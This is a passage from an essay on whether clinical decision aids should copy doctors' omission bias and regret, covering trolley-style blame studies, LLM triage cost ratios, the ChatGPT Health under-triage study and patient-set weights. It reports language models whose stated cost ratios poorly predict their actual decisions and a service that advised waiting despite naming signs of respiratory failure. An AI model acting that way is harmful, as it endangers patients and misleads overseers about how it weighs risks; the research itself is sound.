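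Enck and Condley's article drew several replies in the same journal, not all of which bear on this argument. Ranganathan (2025), in *Agent-Regret and Moral Distress*, asks whether agent-regret differs from moral distress, which clinicians feel when they believe they know the right course but can't take it. An earlier article, *Clinician Moral Distress* (2023), had argued that agent-regret is the characteristic emotion in many situations that clinicians call morally distressing. Van Den Hoven (2025), in *Agent-Regret in Healthcare*, welcomes the concept but wants a more precise account based on evidence about what clinicians experience. Warfield (2025), in *Agent Regret Among Patient Families and Hospital Chaplains*, considers people other than clinicians.

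*How Anticipation of Agent-Regret Can Undermine Clinical Decision-Making* (Thiessen, Schwarze and Ubel, 2025) gives the most damaging reply to the case for keeping clinicians' caution. As the title indicates, the trouble begins when clinicians anticipate the feeling. Williams described agent-regret as a regret "which a person can feel only towards his past actions" (quoted in *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past*, 2024). A lorry driver who kills someone through no fault of his own should feel terrible, but he had no reason to stay at home that morning. Similarly, it is fitting for a clinician to feel such regret after a death that was not their fault, but that doesn't make it fitting to choose a treatment in order to avoid the feeling.

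Surgery shows how regret can distort later decisions. Spaulding and Fischkoff (2025), in *How Should We Understand Regret as a Moral Psychological Experience*, explain that surgeons are especially exposed to regret because they themselves are the instruments of treatment. A surgeon who regrets an operation may withhold surgery in similar circumstances, while one who regrets not operating may push for surgery even when the evidence is against it. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes research by Hemmerich and colleagues on doctors who had a patient die while they were monitoring a small aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. With later patients they brought surgery forward, even when that contradicted guidelines and although the earlier death did not make those patients' aneurysms more dangerous.

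Some of what doctors dread has little to do with the patient. In the focus groups reported in *Risks to the clinician of risk management*, clinicians talked at length about scrutiny, criticism and lost sleep. One said of a possible bad outcome, "I'm held accountable for it I don't fancy making that decision". This reaction is understandable in people working under threat of blame, but it differs from the feeling Williams admired in the driver.

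Defenders can answer that regret also makes doctors better. Spaulding and Fischkoff distinguish constructive regret, which leads surgeons to reflect and improve their technique or communication, from destructive regret, which makes them withdraw or become too conservative. A doctor who couldn't feel one might not feel the other. This is a good reason to want doctors who feel regret, but a weak reason to let regret set the treatment threshold, because a doctor can review the case, change how she talks to patients and still treat the next man at 15%.

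Doctors may also be able to ease regret without changing the treatment. Sommovilla (2025), in *How Might the Use of Shared Decision-Making With a Patient Mitigate Surgeon Regret*, suggests that surgeons may feel less regret after a poor outcome if they shared the key decisions with the patient or the patient's surrogate. He argues that some regret arises from incomplete communication about the options and the prognosis. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, argues that a person can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. If so, a doctor could rightly feel agent-regret after a decision she would make again, and expecting to feel it is not evidence that the decision is wrong.

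### Duties to one patient

A doctor's relationship with her patient gives her duties that she doesn't have toward everyone. Lawyers call some of these fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is someone whom another person relies on to look after his interests, and she must be loyal and not put her own interests first. Care ethics, which grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, similarly holds that many moral duties arise within particular relationships, and that a person meets them by attending closely to someone's needs instead of applying one rule to all.

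This relationship is especially explicit in surgery. Spaulding and Fischkoff describe a "surgical contract" in which the surgeon commits to the operation and the patient agrees to the care that recovery requires. If the patient loses faith in the surgeon halfway through, the treatment can fail even though the operation succeeded. Treatment with anticoagulants can fail in the same way, because they only work if the patient keeps taking them.

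Protecting trust can therefore be a medical reason to wait, and it can go into the treatment threshold. Suppose the man with chest pain is frightened of the drug, and there is a chance q that he will stop seeing his doctor if she presses it on him. Let L be what that would cost his health. The expected gain from treating him is now

pB − (1 − p)H − qL,

and the threshold rises from H/(B + H) to (H + qL)/(B + H). With the earlier values of B = 10 and H = 1, let L = 20. If there is a 5% chance that he will stay away, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%, and at 15% risk she should wait. If the chance is 2%, the threshold is about 13%, and she should treat him. Trust can justify more caution, but only if the danger of losing it is large enough, and doctors have little evidence about its size for any one patient.

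Concern for a patient's trust can also justify less caution. A patient who nearly dies of a clot that his doctor chose not to treat may lose faith in her too, so the calculation should include that risk as well. More generally, special duties don't favor inaction. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown has failed at the job, while a passer-by may have failed only in a modest duty to help. Similarly, if a doctor owes her patient special care, failing to treat his clot becomes more like injuring him. Defending clinicians' tendencies by appealing to loyalty therefore weakens the argument that allowing harm is less serious than doing it.

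Loyalty also raises a question of fairness. A doctor with one bed and two patients shouldn't give the bed to the one she has known longer. Defenders of special duties can accept this, since a duty to attend closely to a patient need not include a right to favor him over someone sicker. The duty does support finding out what he fears and what he would trade for a better chance of survival. She may then set a different threshold for him because of his values. But if she does so because she can't bear the thought of his death, she is putting her feelings ahead of his interests, which has little to do with loyalty.

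### What the record leaves out

Caution may also reflect things a doctor knows that aren't in the record. This argument holds even if there is no moral difference between acting and not acting. A doctor may see that a man is too frail to survive a bleed, that he was unsteady when he walked in and will probably fall, or that he never takes his tablets. These observations may be missing from the data that developers use. If so, an aid that treats her reluctance as bias would discard the only evidence of them.

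She may also doubt whether a trial's results apply to him. Trials often leave out people who are very old or frail, or who have several diseases. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents 80% of second clots, the treatment threshold was 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. Suppose the doctor has good reason to think that in a frail patient the drug would prevent only 40% of clots and do twice the harm. Her threshold is then 0.04/0.4, or 10%. If his risk is 6%, which is above the trial's threshold but below hers, she withholds the drug without giving harm by treatment any extra weight.

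Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart-attack testing provides the clearest evidence that such knowledge can matter. The doctors had seen heart tracings that the first model lacked, and these explained part of their restraint in testing. Mistakes explained another part, since some untested high-risk patients with no recorded signs of frailty came to serious harm.

A doctor's doubt does not always reflect knowledge. Ritov and Baron found that missing information can make people more reluctant to vaccinate even when the overall risk is unchanged. A doctor who says "we don't know how he will react" may be responding in the same way. Uncertainty about a drug changes the expected gain only if it changes her best estimate of the benefit or the harm. If the drug could work either better or worse than average in this patient, that estimate may not change.

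Among patients with the same recorded risk, some will look sicker than their charts suggest and others healthier. A doctor who departs from the aid's advice because she knows something the chart omits should therefore sometimes treat patients whom the aid advises against treating. If she departs from it only to withhold treatment, such knowledge is a less likely explanation, although a general doubt about one trial could produce the same pattern.

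Defenders may reply that doctors can't always put what they notice into words, so an aid should defer to them when they hesitate. That is reasonable for a single decision at the bedside, but a poor reason to train an aid on the hesitation itself. The aid would repeat the caution prompted by one patient's frailty with other patients who have similar charts but aren't frail. Developers would do better to record the missing facts where they can, or to let the doctor enter them and see how the estimate changes.

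### Software that only recommends

The first three arguments concern people who act, feel and have patients. They are much weaker for a decision aid that only recommends a course of action, because it does not treat anyone.

Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, a decision aid neither injects a patient by displaying "start heparin" nor stands by while he dies by displaying "wait". Both are recommendations, and a doctor decides what to do. If the software contributes to a death, it contributes as much by wrongly advising waiting as by wrongly advising treatment.

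One could argue that good advice has to suit the person who receives it. A lawyer shouldn't recommend something the client has no right to do, even if it might turn out well. Similarly, if a doctor must give more weight to harm she causes than to harm she allows, an aid that ignores this duty may be recommending that she do wrong. This would justify building the extra weight into the aid, but only as much as the doctor's duty requires, which is little when the patient accepts the risks of treatment. Software that carries out treatment itself, such as a pump that adjusts a drug without waiting for approval, would be a harder case.

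Agent-regret is even less suited to a machine that only advises. A risk score has no sense of itself as having done particular things, and its developers don't make it more conscientious by making it hesitant. The doctor who follows it may still feel regret. An aid can help her by showing the estimates behind its advice, so that after a bad outcome she can see what she knew at the time. It can also do harm by letting her blame the software for her decision, which Enck and Condley would presumably dislike, since they want clinicians' agency acknowledged.

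Doctors have special duties to their own patients, but an aid that thousands of doctors use has no patient of its own. If it gave every patient the extra weight that a devoted doctor gives hers, those weights would cancel out whenever patients competed for the same bed. Developers and hospitals do owe patients some loyalty. They should not, for instance, tune an aid to save money while presenting its advice as medical. A doctor can also express her loyalty by giving the aid information about what her patient fears, has refused before and would accept. Neither kind of loyalty requires the aid to imitate her attachment to him.

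### How people judge machines that act or hold back

If people expect a machine to share human reluctance to cause harm, they may reject an aid that lacks it. Psychologists have tested this expectation mostly with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, made the first comparison between humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. In the story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could divert a runaway train, saving the miners on board but killing one on the other track. People blamed the robot more than the human for not diverting the train.

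A reanalysis of one of these experiments found that 73.5% of people thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be chance. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, report those figures alongside two larger experiments of their own. The first used Japanese participants and the train story. The second used Japanese and American participants and a more graphic story in which the agent opens a chute, so that a miner falls to his death. Participants gave their blame on a slider from none to the most possible, and the averages were:

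| Story | Human acts | Robot acts | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the train | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Opening the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed robots more than humans for holding back, and blamed the two about equally for acting. They still blamed the robot more for acting than for holding back, but in the chute story this gap was about 19 points for the robot, compared with 27 for the human. The interaction between agent and decision was small in that experiment (d = 0.15), and the higher blame for a robot's inaction was not significant among the Americans alone. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average interaction of d = 0.25 across earlier American studies with more than 3,000 people. They suggest that people can more easily imagine why a human would hesitate than why a robot would.

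A machine's appearance seems to affect how people judge it. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings to the mining story and found that people judged a robot differently from a human only when it looked mechanical. They blamed an AI with no body more for acting than for holding back, just as they did a human. Most decision aids have no body, so the results for mechanical robots may not apply to them.

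Only one of these experiments tested advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, told 555 people that the repairman asks a human or robot assistant what to do about the train. On a scale from 0 to 10, average blame for advising him to divert it was 3.30 for the human and 4.16 for the robot. Blame for advising him to leave it alone was 3.39 for the human and 5.26 for the robot. Recommending inaction therefore did not reduce blame for the human adviser. People also trusted both kinds of adviser more when they recommended action (an average of 4.66 out of 7) than when they recommended inaction (3.92).

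This is some evidence that people don't want advisers to show omission bias, even if they forgive it in the person who has to act, but it is far from conclusive. The test of whether advice affected blame differently for robots and humans was inconclusive. The researchers also excluded the 38.9% of participants in the robot condition who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. And the advice concerned one miner's life against the lives of four others, whereas a doctor's patient faces the risks of both treatment and no treatment.

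Bigman and Gray found in nine studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions in medicine and other fields, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Laakasuo and colleagues found that the dislike depends on the decision. They asked 628 people about a man who had been in a coma for five years and would probably never wake. On a seven-point scale, people approved of turning off his life support 0.76 points more when a human doctor decided than when a robot did. Their approval of keeping him alive did not depend on who decided. A Czech sample showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for turning off life support.

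The gap remained when the AI only made recommendations. In Finnish and English-speaking samples, people approved more of turning off life support when humans both recommended it and made the decision than when an AI supervisor recommended it, whether a human or a robot then decided. The differences were 0.57 and 0.77 points. In the mining stories, people judged a machine more harshly for not acting, but here they judged it more harshly for recommending an action that would end in death. A developer who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of experiments.

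Other findings count against the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and not on whether the agent was a human or a machine.

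The pattern in the medical cases may arise partly because people distrust a machine's competence. When Laakasuo and colleagues described both the human and the robot as highly competent, the gap for turning off life support fell to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. However, a gap of 0.47 in favor of the human appeared for keeping the patient alive. The researchers treat all their studies as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. But if people doubt an aid's competence, evidence that it is accurate might make them more willing to accept it than copying doctors' caution would. Starr and colleagues add that it may be better for robots to give the advice with the most ethical results than the advice that people blame least.

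## The case for letting patients or institutions set the weights

An aid can correct clinicians' tendencies by weighting harm from treatment and harm from not treating equally, or keep those tendencies by giving harm from treatment extra weight. Either way, its developers choose the weights, and some people think they shouldn't. They think an aid should estimate probabilities as accurately as it can, take the weights from someone entitled to set them, and show both the probabilities and the weights.

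Suppose an aid estimates that the man with chest pain has a 15% chance of a clot. By the threshold formula, treating and waiting are equally good if missing a clot is (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating him needlessly, which here is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The aid could show the man and his doctor that the drug is the better choice if they think missing a clot is worse than that. If the doctor still wants to wait, she and the man can work out whether she doubts the 15% or weighs the harms differently.

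This view would keep omission bias out of the aid's probability estimates but let a patient include it in the weights given to outcomes. If he would rather run a larger risk of dying from a clot than a smaller risk of dying from a drug, the aid can apply that preference to his case only. The patient should also decide how much risk to accept, regardless of how his doctor feels about him.

A competent adult has the best claim to set the weights on risks to their own body. An institution has a claim when patients compete for the same beds or scanners. Someone also has to choose a default for patients who can't speak for themselves.

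*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view for emergency triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. The paper argues that no single cost ratio is right everywhere. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and a parent worried about a child at midnight may reasonably want different ratios. But a model that recommends an action always applies some ratio, even if nobody has specified it.

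### Recovering a model's cost ratio

Asking a model for its cost ratio is an unreliable way to find it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model configurations on diagnostic problems about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The reported ratios often gave missed cases more weight than the models' decisions did. Combined with each model's own probability estimates, its reported ratio predicted between 24% and 58% of its decisions. A ratio inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%.

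Yamin, Kelly and their coauthors infer the ratio from two queries to the model. In one case, a 58-year-old former smoker has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. The researchers first ask for the probability that he needs emergency care, without mentioning the harm of a wrong decision. Then, in a fresh conversation, they ask whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no. After many cases, they look for the probability at which the model switches from no to yes. If it switches at about 1 in 11, it behaves as though a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and a switch at 10 in 11 implies the reverse.

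Real decisions don't switch so cleanly, so the researchers fit a logistic curve. Let M be the cost of a missed emergency and U the cost of an unnecessary referral. Keeping a patient at home has an expected cost of pM, and referring him has an expected cost of (1 − p)U. In the standard model of such choices, the chance of a referral is

1/(1 + e^−(pM − (1 − p)U)).

This equals one half at the threshold, p = U/(M + U). Fitting the curve to the decisions gives the cost ratio, M/U. Yamin and colleagues applied the method to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. A rule using a model's own probabilities and fitted cost ratio generally matched 80% to 100% of that model's decisions.

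However, the method treats the models' probabilities as accurate, and most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities didn't match how often patients needed emergency care. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk for patients whose true risk is 30%, and refers anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. Its recovered cost ratio is 4, which looks cautious. Yet it keeps patients with a 30% risk at home, which makes sense only if a missed emergency is less than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A recovered ratio therefore describes how a model acts on its own estimates, and patients may be less safe than the ratio suggests.

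### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers consumers' health questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it on 60 scenarios. Three physicians decided how urgent each scenario was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but under-triaged more than half of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

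The asthma answer suggests that the fault may lie in the weights, since the model had picked up the danger signs. Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the study to test this idea. Like the original researchers, they set aside 384 borderline versions in which physicians agreed that the patient needed prompt attention but were unsure about the emergency department. In the remaining 576, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. (Only 64 of the 576 were emergencies. At 16 versions per scenario, that is just four scenarios.)

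ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, so Yamin and colleagues asked that model and several others for the probability that each of the same cases was an emergency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers didn't specify how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of non-emergencies. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

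Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage, but their own result makes this doubtful. A model that only changed its weights would refer more patients of every kind, so it would catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms. Catching more emergencies without more false alarms means that the earlier decisions did not make full use of the model's own probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and suggest that it may not have followed any single set of weights. They also couldn't rerun the service, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards.

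The question's format may have contributed too. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, note that Ramaswamy's team made ChatGPT Health choose from four lettered options and told it not to ask clarifying questions. They gave five other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. With lettered options, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. When the models could answer in their own words, both recommended it all 25 times. Two Claude models got every trial right in both formats. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and removing the restrictions from the original prompts made some models worse. Still, if the answer format can change decisions this much, it can also change the cost ratio that someone infers from them. Yamin and colleagues used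 a forced yes or no, so their ratios may not hold for a model talking freely with a patient.

The probability also includes a value judgment. Whether someone "needs" emergency care depends partly on how much risk is acceptable at home, which is presumably why physicians were unsure about the 384 borderline versions. When Yamin and colleagues counted such cases as emergencies, in a larger set of 1,248, the models separated emergencies from non-emergencies less well. In their high-reasoning settings, they correctly ranked a random pair, one from each group, 88% to 94% of the time. An aid that keeps estimates separate from weights would do better to predict events, such as a clot or a death within 30 days, than need.

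### Defaults and stated ratios

In the same 1,248 cases, all the models' default weights favored avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and some strongly, and the strength of this preference changed with how much reasoning the model did. A hospital that switches models, or reduces the reasoning to save money, may therefore change how its aid trades one harm against another without anyone deciding to.

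Yamin and colleagues then told the models how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios that ranged from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of that range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

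The older models in the study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues were harder to steer. They usually moved toward the stated ratio, but some overshot it and others moved away. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Telling a model the true probability of disease also changed its apparent weights, making it less willing to defer a decision even though the researchers had given it no new information about costs. A developer therefore can't assume that giving a model better probabilities will leave its weights unchanged.

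A hospital can avoid some of these problems by applying the weights outside the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the hospital's clinicians choose a cost ratio and review a modest sample of local cases. Software can then find the probability cutoff that minimizes total cost in that sample and apply it to new patients. If the model always underestimates risk, the cutoff will be lower. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its estimates and the true risks stays stable, so the hospital would have to repeat the process periodically.

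### Which physicians would an aid inherit from?

Anyone who wants an aid to keep clinicians' values has to say which clinicians. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, show how much the choice could matter. They built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want intensive care to continue, but some clinicians think it has become disproportionate, and the alternative is to take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

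In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no more variable on the cases that divided physicians most. One physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times, so this doesn't show that models are unusually rigid. But patients who all use one model would mostly get the same advice, while patients of 25 physicians would get a mixture. Physicians split less often in ordinary practice than on these dilemmas, because reviewers rejected candidate cases that clinical evidence could settle.

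Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each decision-maker gives to the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. Physicians reviewed labels that mark whether each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). For each principle v, the difference between the two options' labels is Δ_v. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then

w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

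where A, B, N and J stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. A regression finds the weights w that best fit the 50 decisions, and a final step converts them into shares that add up to 100%. The table shows the pooled physicians, with the physicians and models that gave non-maleficence the least and most weight, and GPT-5.2 for comparison.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
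|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with least weight on non-maleficence | 33.8% | 63.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Physician with most weight on non-maleficence | 30.0% | 13.6% | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |

The other nine models gave non-maleficence between 8.5% and 32.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it more weight than any physician did.

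These shares are rough estimates. Each physician's profile is based on 50 single choices, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the researchers couldn't rule out equal weights on all four principles. When other physicians relabeled the cases, only half of the models kept the same top principle. A high share for non-maleficence also does not indicate omission bias. In one dilemma about a psychiatric emergency, holding the patient against his will is an act, but it is labeled as promoting non-maleficence because it may prevent harm.

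The split votes don't depend on the labels, and they alone are a problem for anyone who wants an aid to inherit physicians' values. If physicians divide 55 to 45 and the aid always gives the majority's answer, it leaves out a view that nearly half of them hold. It could instead give each answer in proportion to the votes, but then a patient's advice would depend on chance. Hospital patients' advice already depends partly on which doctor is on duty, though they can ask for another. A developer could also copy only the best physicians, but picking them requires a standard for good values, which the developer could apply to the aid directly.

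Letting patients set the weights avoids this choice in cases like the newborn's, where much of the disagreement is about what matters most. But it doesn't remove the choice entirely, because the aid still needs default weights.

### When patients say what they want

A patient is more likely to say that he dreads side effects than to enter a numerical weight for them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how four models respond to such statements. Each model received a cancer case and a heart case, both based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. Each case included either one of 12 patient statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

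GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5 when the patient stated no preference, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Statements about risk tolerance moved the ratings most, and statements about autonomy least. When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in that direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

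A small shift in a recommendation isn't necessarily a failure. A man having a heart attack may dislike burdensome treatment and still be best served by the same advice, and Basu had no independent standard for how far a recommendation should move. A recommendation that fails to move in the expected direction is harder to defend. The study had only two cases and one answer per condition, so it can't show how common that is, but it does give a reason to distrust an aid's statement that it has considered what the patient wants.

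Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. Making it list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced its response. Making it score each treatment against several criteria helped a little, though the gain could have been due to chance. Newer models followed numerical ratios much more closely in the triage study, so turning a patient's preferences into a number and applying it outside the model may work better. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

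### Patients' own regret

The objection to letting a doctor's regret set the threshold doesn't apply to the patient's own regret. If a woman would be miserable for years after an operation, that is a harm to her, and she can reasonably count it when deciding whether to have the operation.

In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* (2016), Speck and colleagues tested whether information about regret would change such a choice. They asked 184 healthy women, with an average age of 22, to imagine having early breast cancer and choose between a lumpectomy, which removes the tumor, and a mastectomy, which removes the breast. Everyone received a brochure about the options. Some brochures added published rates of regret after surgery, taken from two studies of women who had had mastectomies, in which 24.1% and 11.4% reported regret. Among women with the standard brochure, 77% chose lumpectomy,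 compared with 91% of those who also read about regret.

The researchers take this as a reason to include anticipated regret in shared decisions, but it is equally a warning about how easily an aid can steer people. The experiment couldn't show whether the extra information led to better choices, since none of the women had cancer or lived with the result. A regret rate among women who had mastectomies also doesn't show how many of them would have regretted a lumpectomy.

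*Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent* (Lanphier and Fyfe, 2025) argues that clinicians should not raise the prospect of regret when they seek consent. It argues that patients can learn about their own values by asking themselves "might I regret this?", but that the same question from a clinician tends to impose the clinician's values. Its main examples are abortion and sterilization. Doctors often warn women that they might regret these procedures, but rarely warn anyone that they might regret parenthood. Two studies found similar rates of regret after vasectomy and after tubal ligation, in which a surgeon blocks or cuts a woman's fallopian tubes. One called regret after vasectomy "very rare" and made no recommendation about counseling, while the other advised counseling women that future desires are unpredictable.

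They think statistics don't solve the problem, because a regret rate doesn't show why people felt regret or whether those reasons apply to this patient. Their objection would apply to an aid that shows such rates unprompted, but not to one that lets a patient enter her own worries about regret.

Their argument is persuasive where regret is a polite way to discourage a choice. It is weaker for breast surgery, where a woman may learn from earlier patients' reports something about living with the result that she couldn't easily imagine. Even there, an aid that gives regret rates should give them for both options, along with the reasons people gave. Lanphier and Fyfe think it more useful to learn what information would have helped people avoid a choice they regretted.

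### Finding a patient's weights

The brochure experiment supports the objection that patients may not have stable weights for an aid to use. If a few added figures can move 14% of people from one operation to another, an aid that asks for preferences may partly create them. Lanphier and Fyfe draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what people value in ways they can't foresee. Someone who dreads disability before a stroke may weigh it differently after living with it.

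But doctors' weights aren't stable either. When Sreeramareddy and colleagues interviewed tuberculosis physicians, the physicians' treatment threshold depended heavily on the question they were asked. The instability of patients' weights therefore doesn't justify handing the choice back to clinicians, though it is a reason not to treat one answer from a patient as final.

A rough answer is often enough. Suppose a man can say only that missing a clot would be between 4 and 19 times as bad as treating him needlessly. His treatment threshold is then between 5% and 20%. Whatever his exact weight, he should take the drug if his risk is 30% and should not if it is 2%. He needs to think harder only if his risk is between 5% and 20%, and an aid could tell his doctor when that happens.

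Stating a ratio is also easier than it sounds. A cost ratio of 10 means accepting up to ten unnecessary treatments to catch one more case, so the doctor can ask the patient how many people like him he would accept treating needlessly to help one who has a clot. Wording can still distort the answer, as it did in Ritov and Baron's vaccination studies, so an aid could ask in two ways, perhaps once for a ratio and once for a separate rating of each outcome. If the two answers lead to different treatments, the patient and his doctor should discuss the difference before relying on either.

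Some patients will show omission bias themselves, as people did when Spranca and colleagues asked them to imagine being the patient. The aid should then show them how much risk their preference adds. If a patient understands that refusing a procedure leaves him at greater risk and still refuses, the choice is his. A parent who refuses a vaccine that is safer for a child than going without has a weaker claim to decide, because the child bears the extra risk, and so do other people's children if the disease is infectious.

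Unconscious patients can't state any weights, and some others will decline to. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system that hasn't been given priorities either ask for them or apply an explicit default that puts safety first. That is good advice for triage, where an unnecessary visit is usually much less harmful than a missed emergency. But putting safety first doesn't determine what to do about the suspected clot, because both the clot and the drug can kill, so a hospital would have to choose a specific ratio and defend it.

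### Institutions and their own costs

A hospital or insurer that sets the weights may be thinking of its budget. It could tell a triage aid that an unnecessary visit is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, and some of the models tested by Yamin and colleagues would largely comply. Yamin and colleagues treat Claude's muted response to extreme ratios as a lack of precision, but here it would protect patients.

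Supporters of open weights can answer that money already influences care and that a written ratio is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Basu describes a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels that would disclose an AI system's default values, much as food labels list nutrients. The labels would separate values about allocating resources from those about the individual patient's care, so a reader could see whether an aid advises staying home because the risk is low or because the emergency department is full. Because GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case, Basu concludes that a model would need a separate label for each field of medicine.

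A label won't help much if a patient has only one hospital within reach or can't change insurers. Institutions therefore need limits as well as disclosure. A hospital could reasonably set weights only on resources that other patients need, leaving the patient to weigh the risks to his own body. If his weights favor coming in and the hospital's favor staying home, the aid should show him both results. A regulator or other outside body could also set a minimum weight for missed emergencies.

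Leaving the weights to doctors wouldn't keep cost out of the decision either. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives do.

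## How far omission bias and regret shape physicians' choices

The original experiments on omission bias mostly tested laypeople. Training might protect doctors from the bias, since they see the effects of untreated disease as well as those of drugs. Training might also make no difference, or the bias might be stronger in doctors because they have to face the patient's family afterwards. Researchers have studied this with surveys and interviews and, more convincingly, with records of what doctors prescribed and how they delivered babies.

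### An experiment on lung specialists

Aberegg and colleagues (2005), in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 500 members of the American College of Chest Physicians. It asked for their opinions about what matters in clinical decisions and included case descriptions in one of two randomly assigned forms. Both forms described the same patients, but only one allowed the doctor to end up with the worse strategy by doing nothing and leaving things as they were.

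In a case of suspected pulmonary embolism, 71% of doctors chose the worse strategy when they could do so by doing nothing, compared with 53% when they couldn't. For a patient in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure due to infection, the figures were 50% and 29%. In another case, on whether to prescribe tube feeding, they were nearly the same (54% and 50%).

Because the forms were randomized, the gaps in the first two cases are good evidence that the inactive option made doctors more likely to choose the worse strategy. But only 125 doctors replied, so the true gap in the embolism case could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 percentage points. The experiment also can't separate omission bias from status quo bias, because the inactive option preserved the status quo. And over half of the doctors chose the worse strategy for the embolism even without the inactive option, so most of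 the error had some other cause.

### The regret-based threshold

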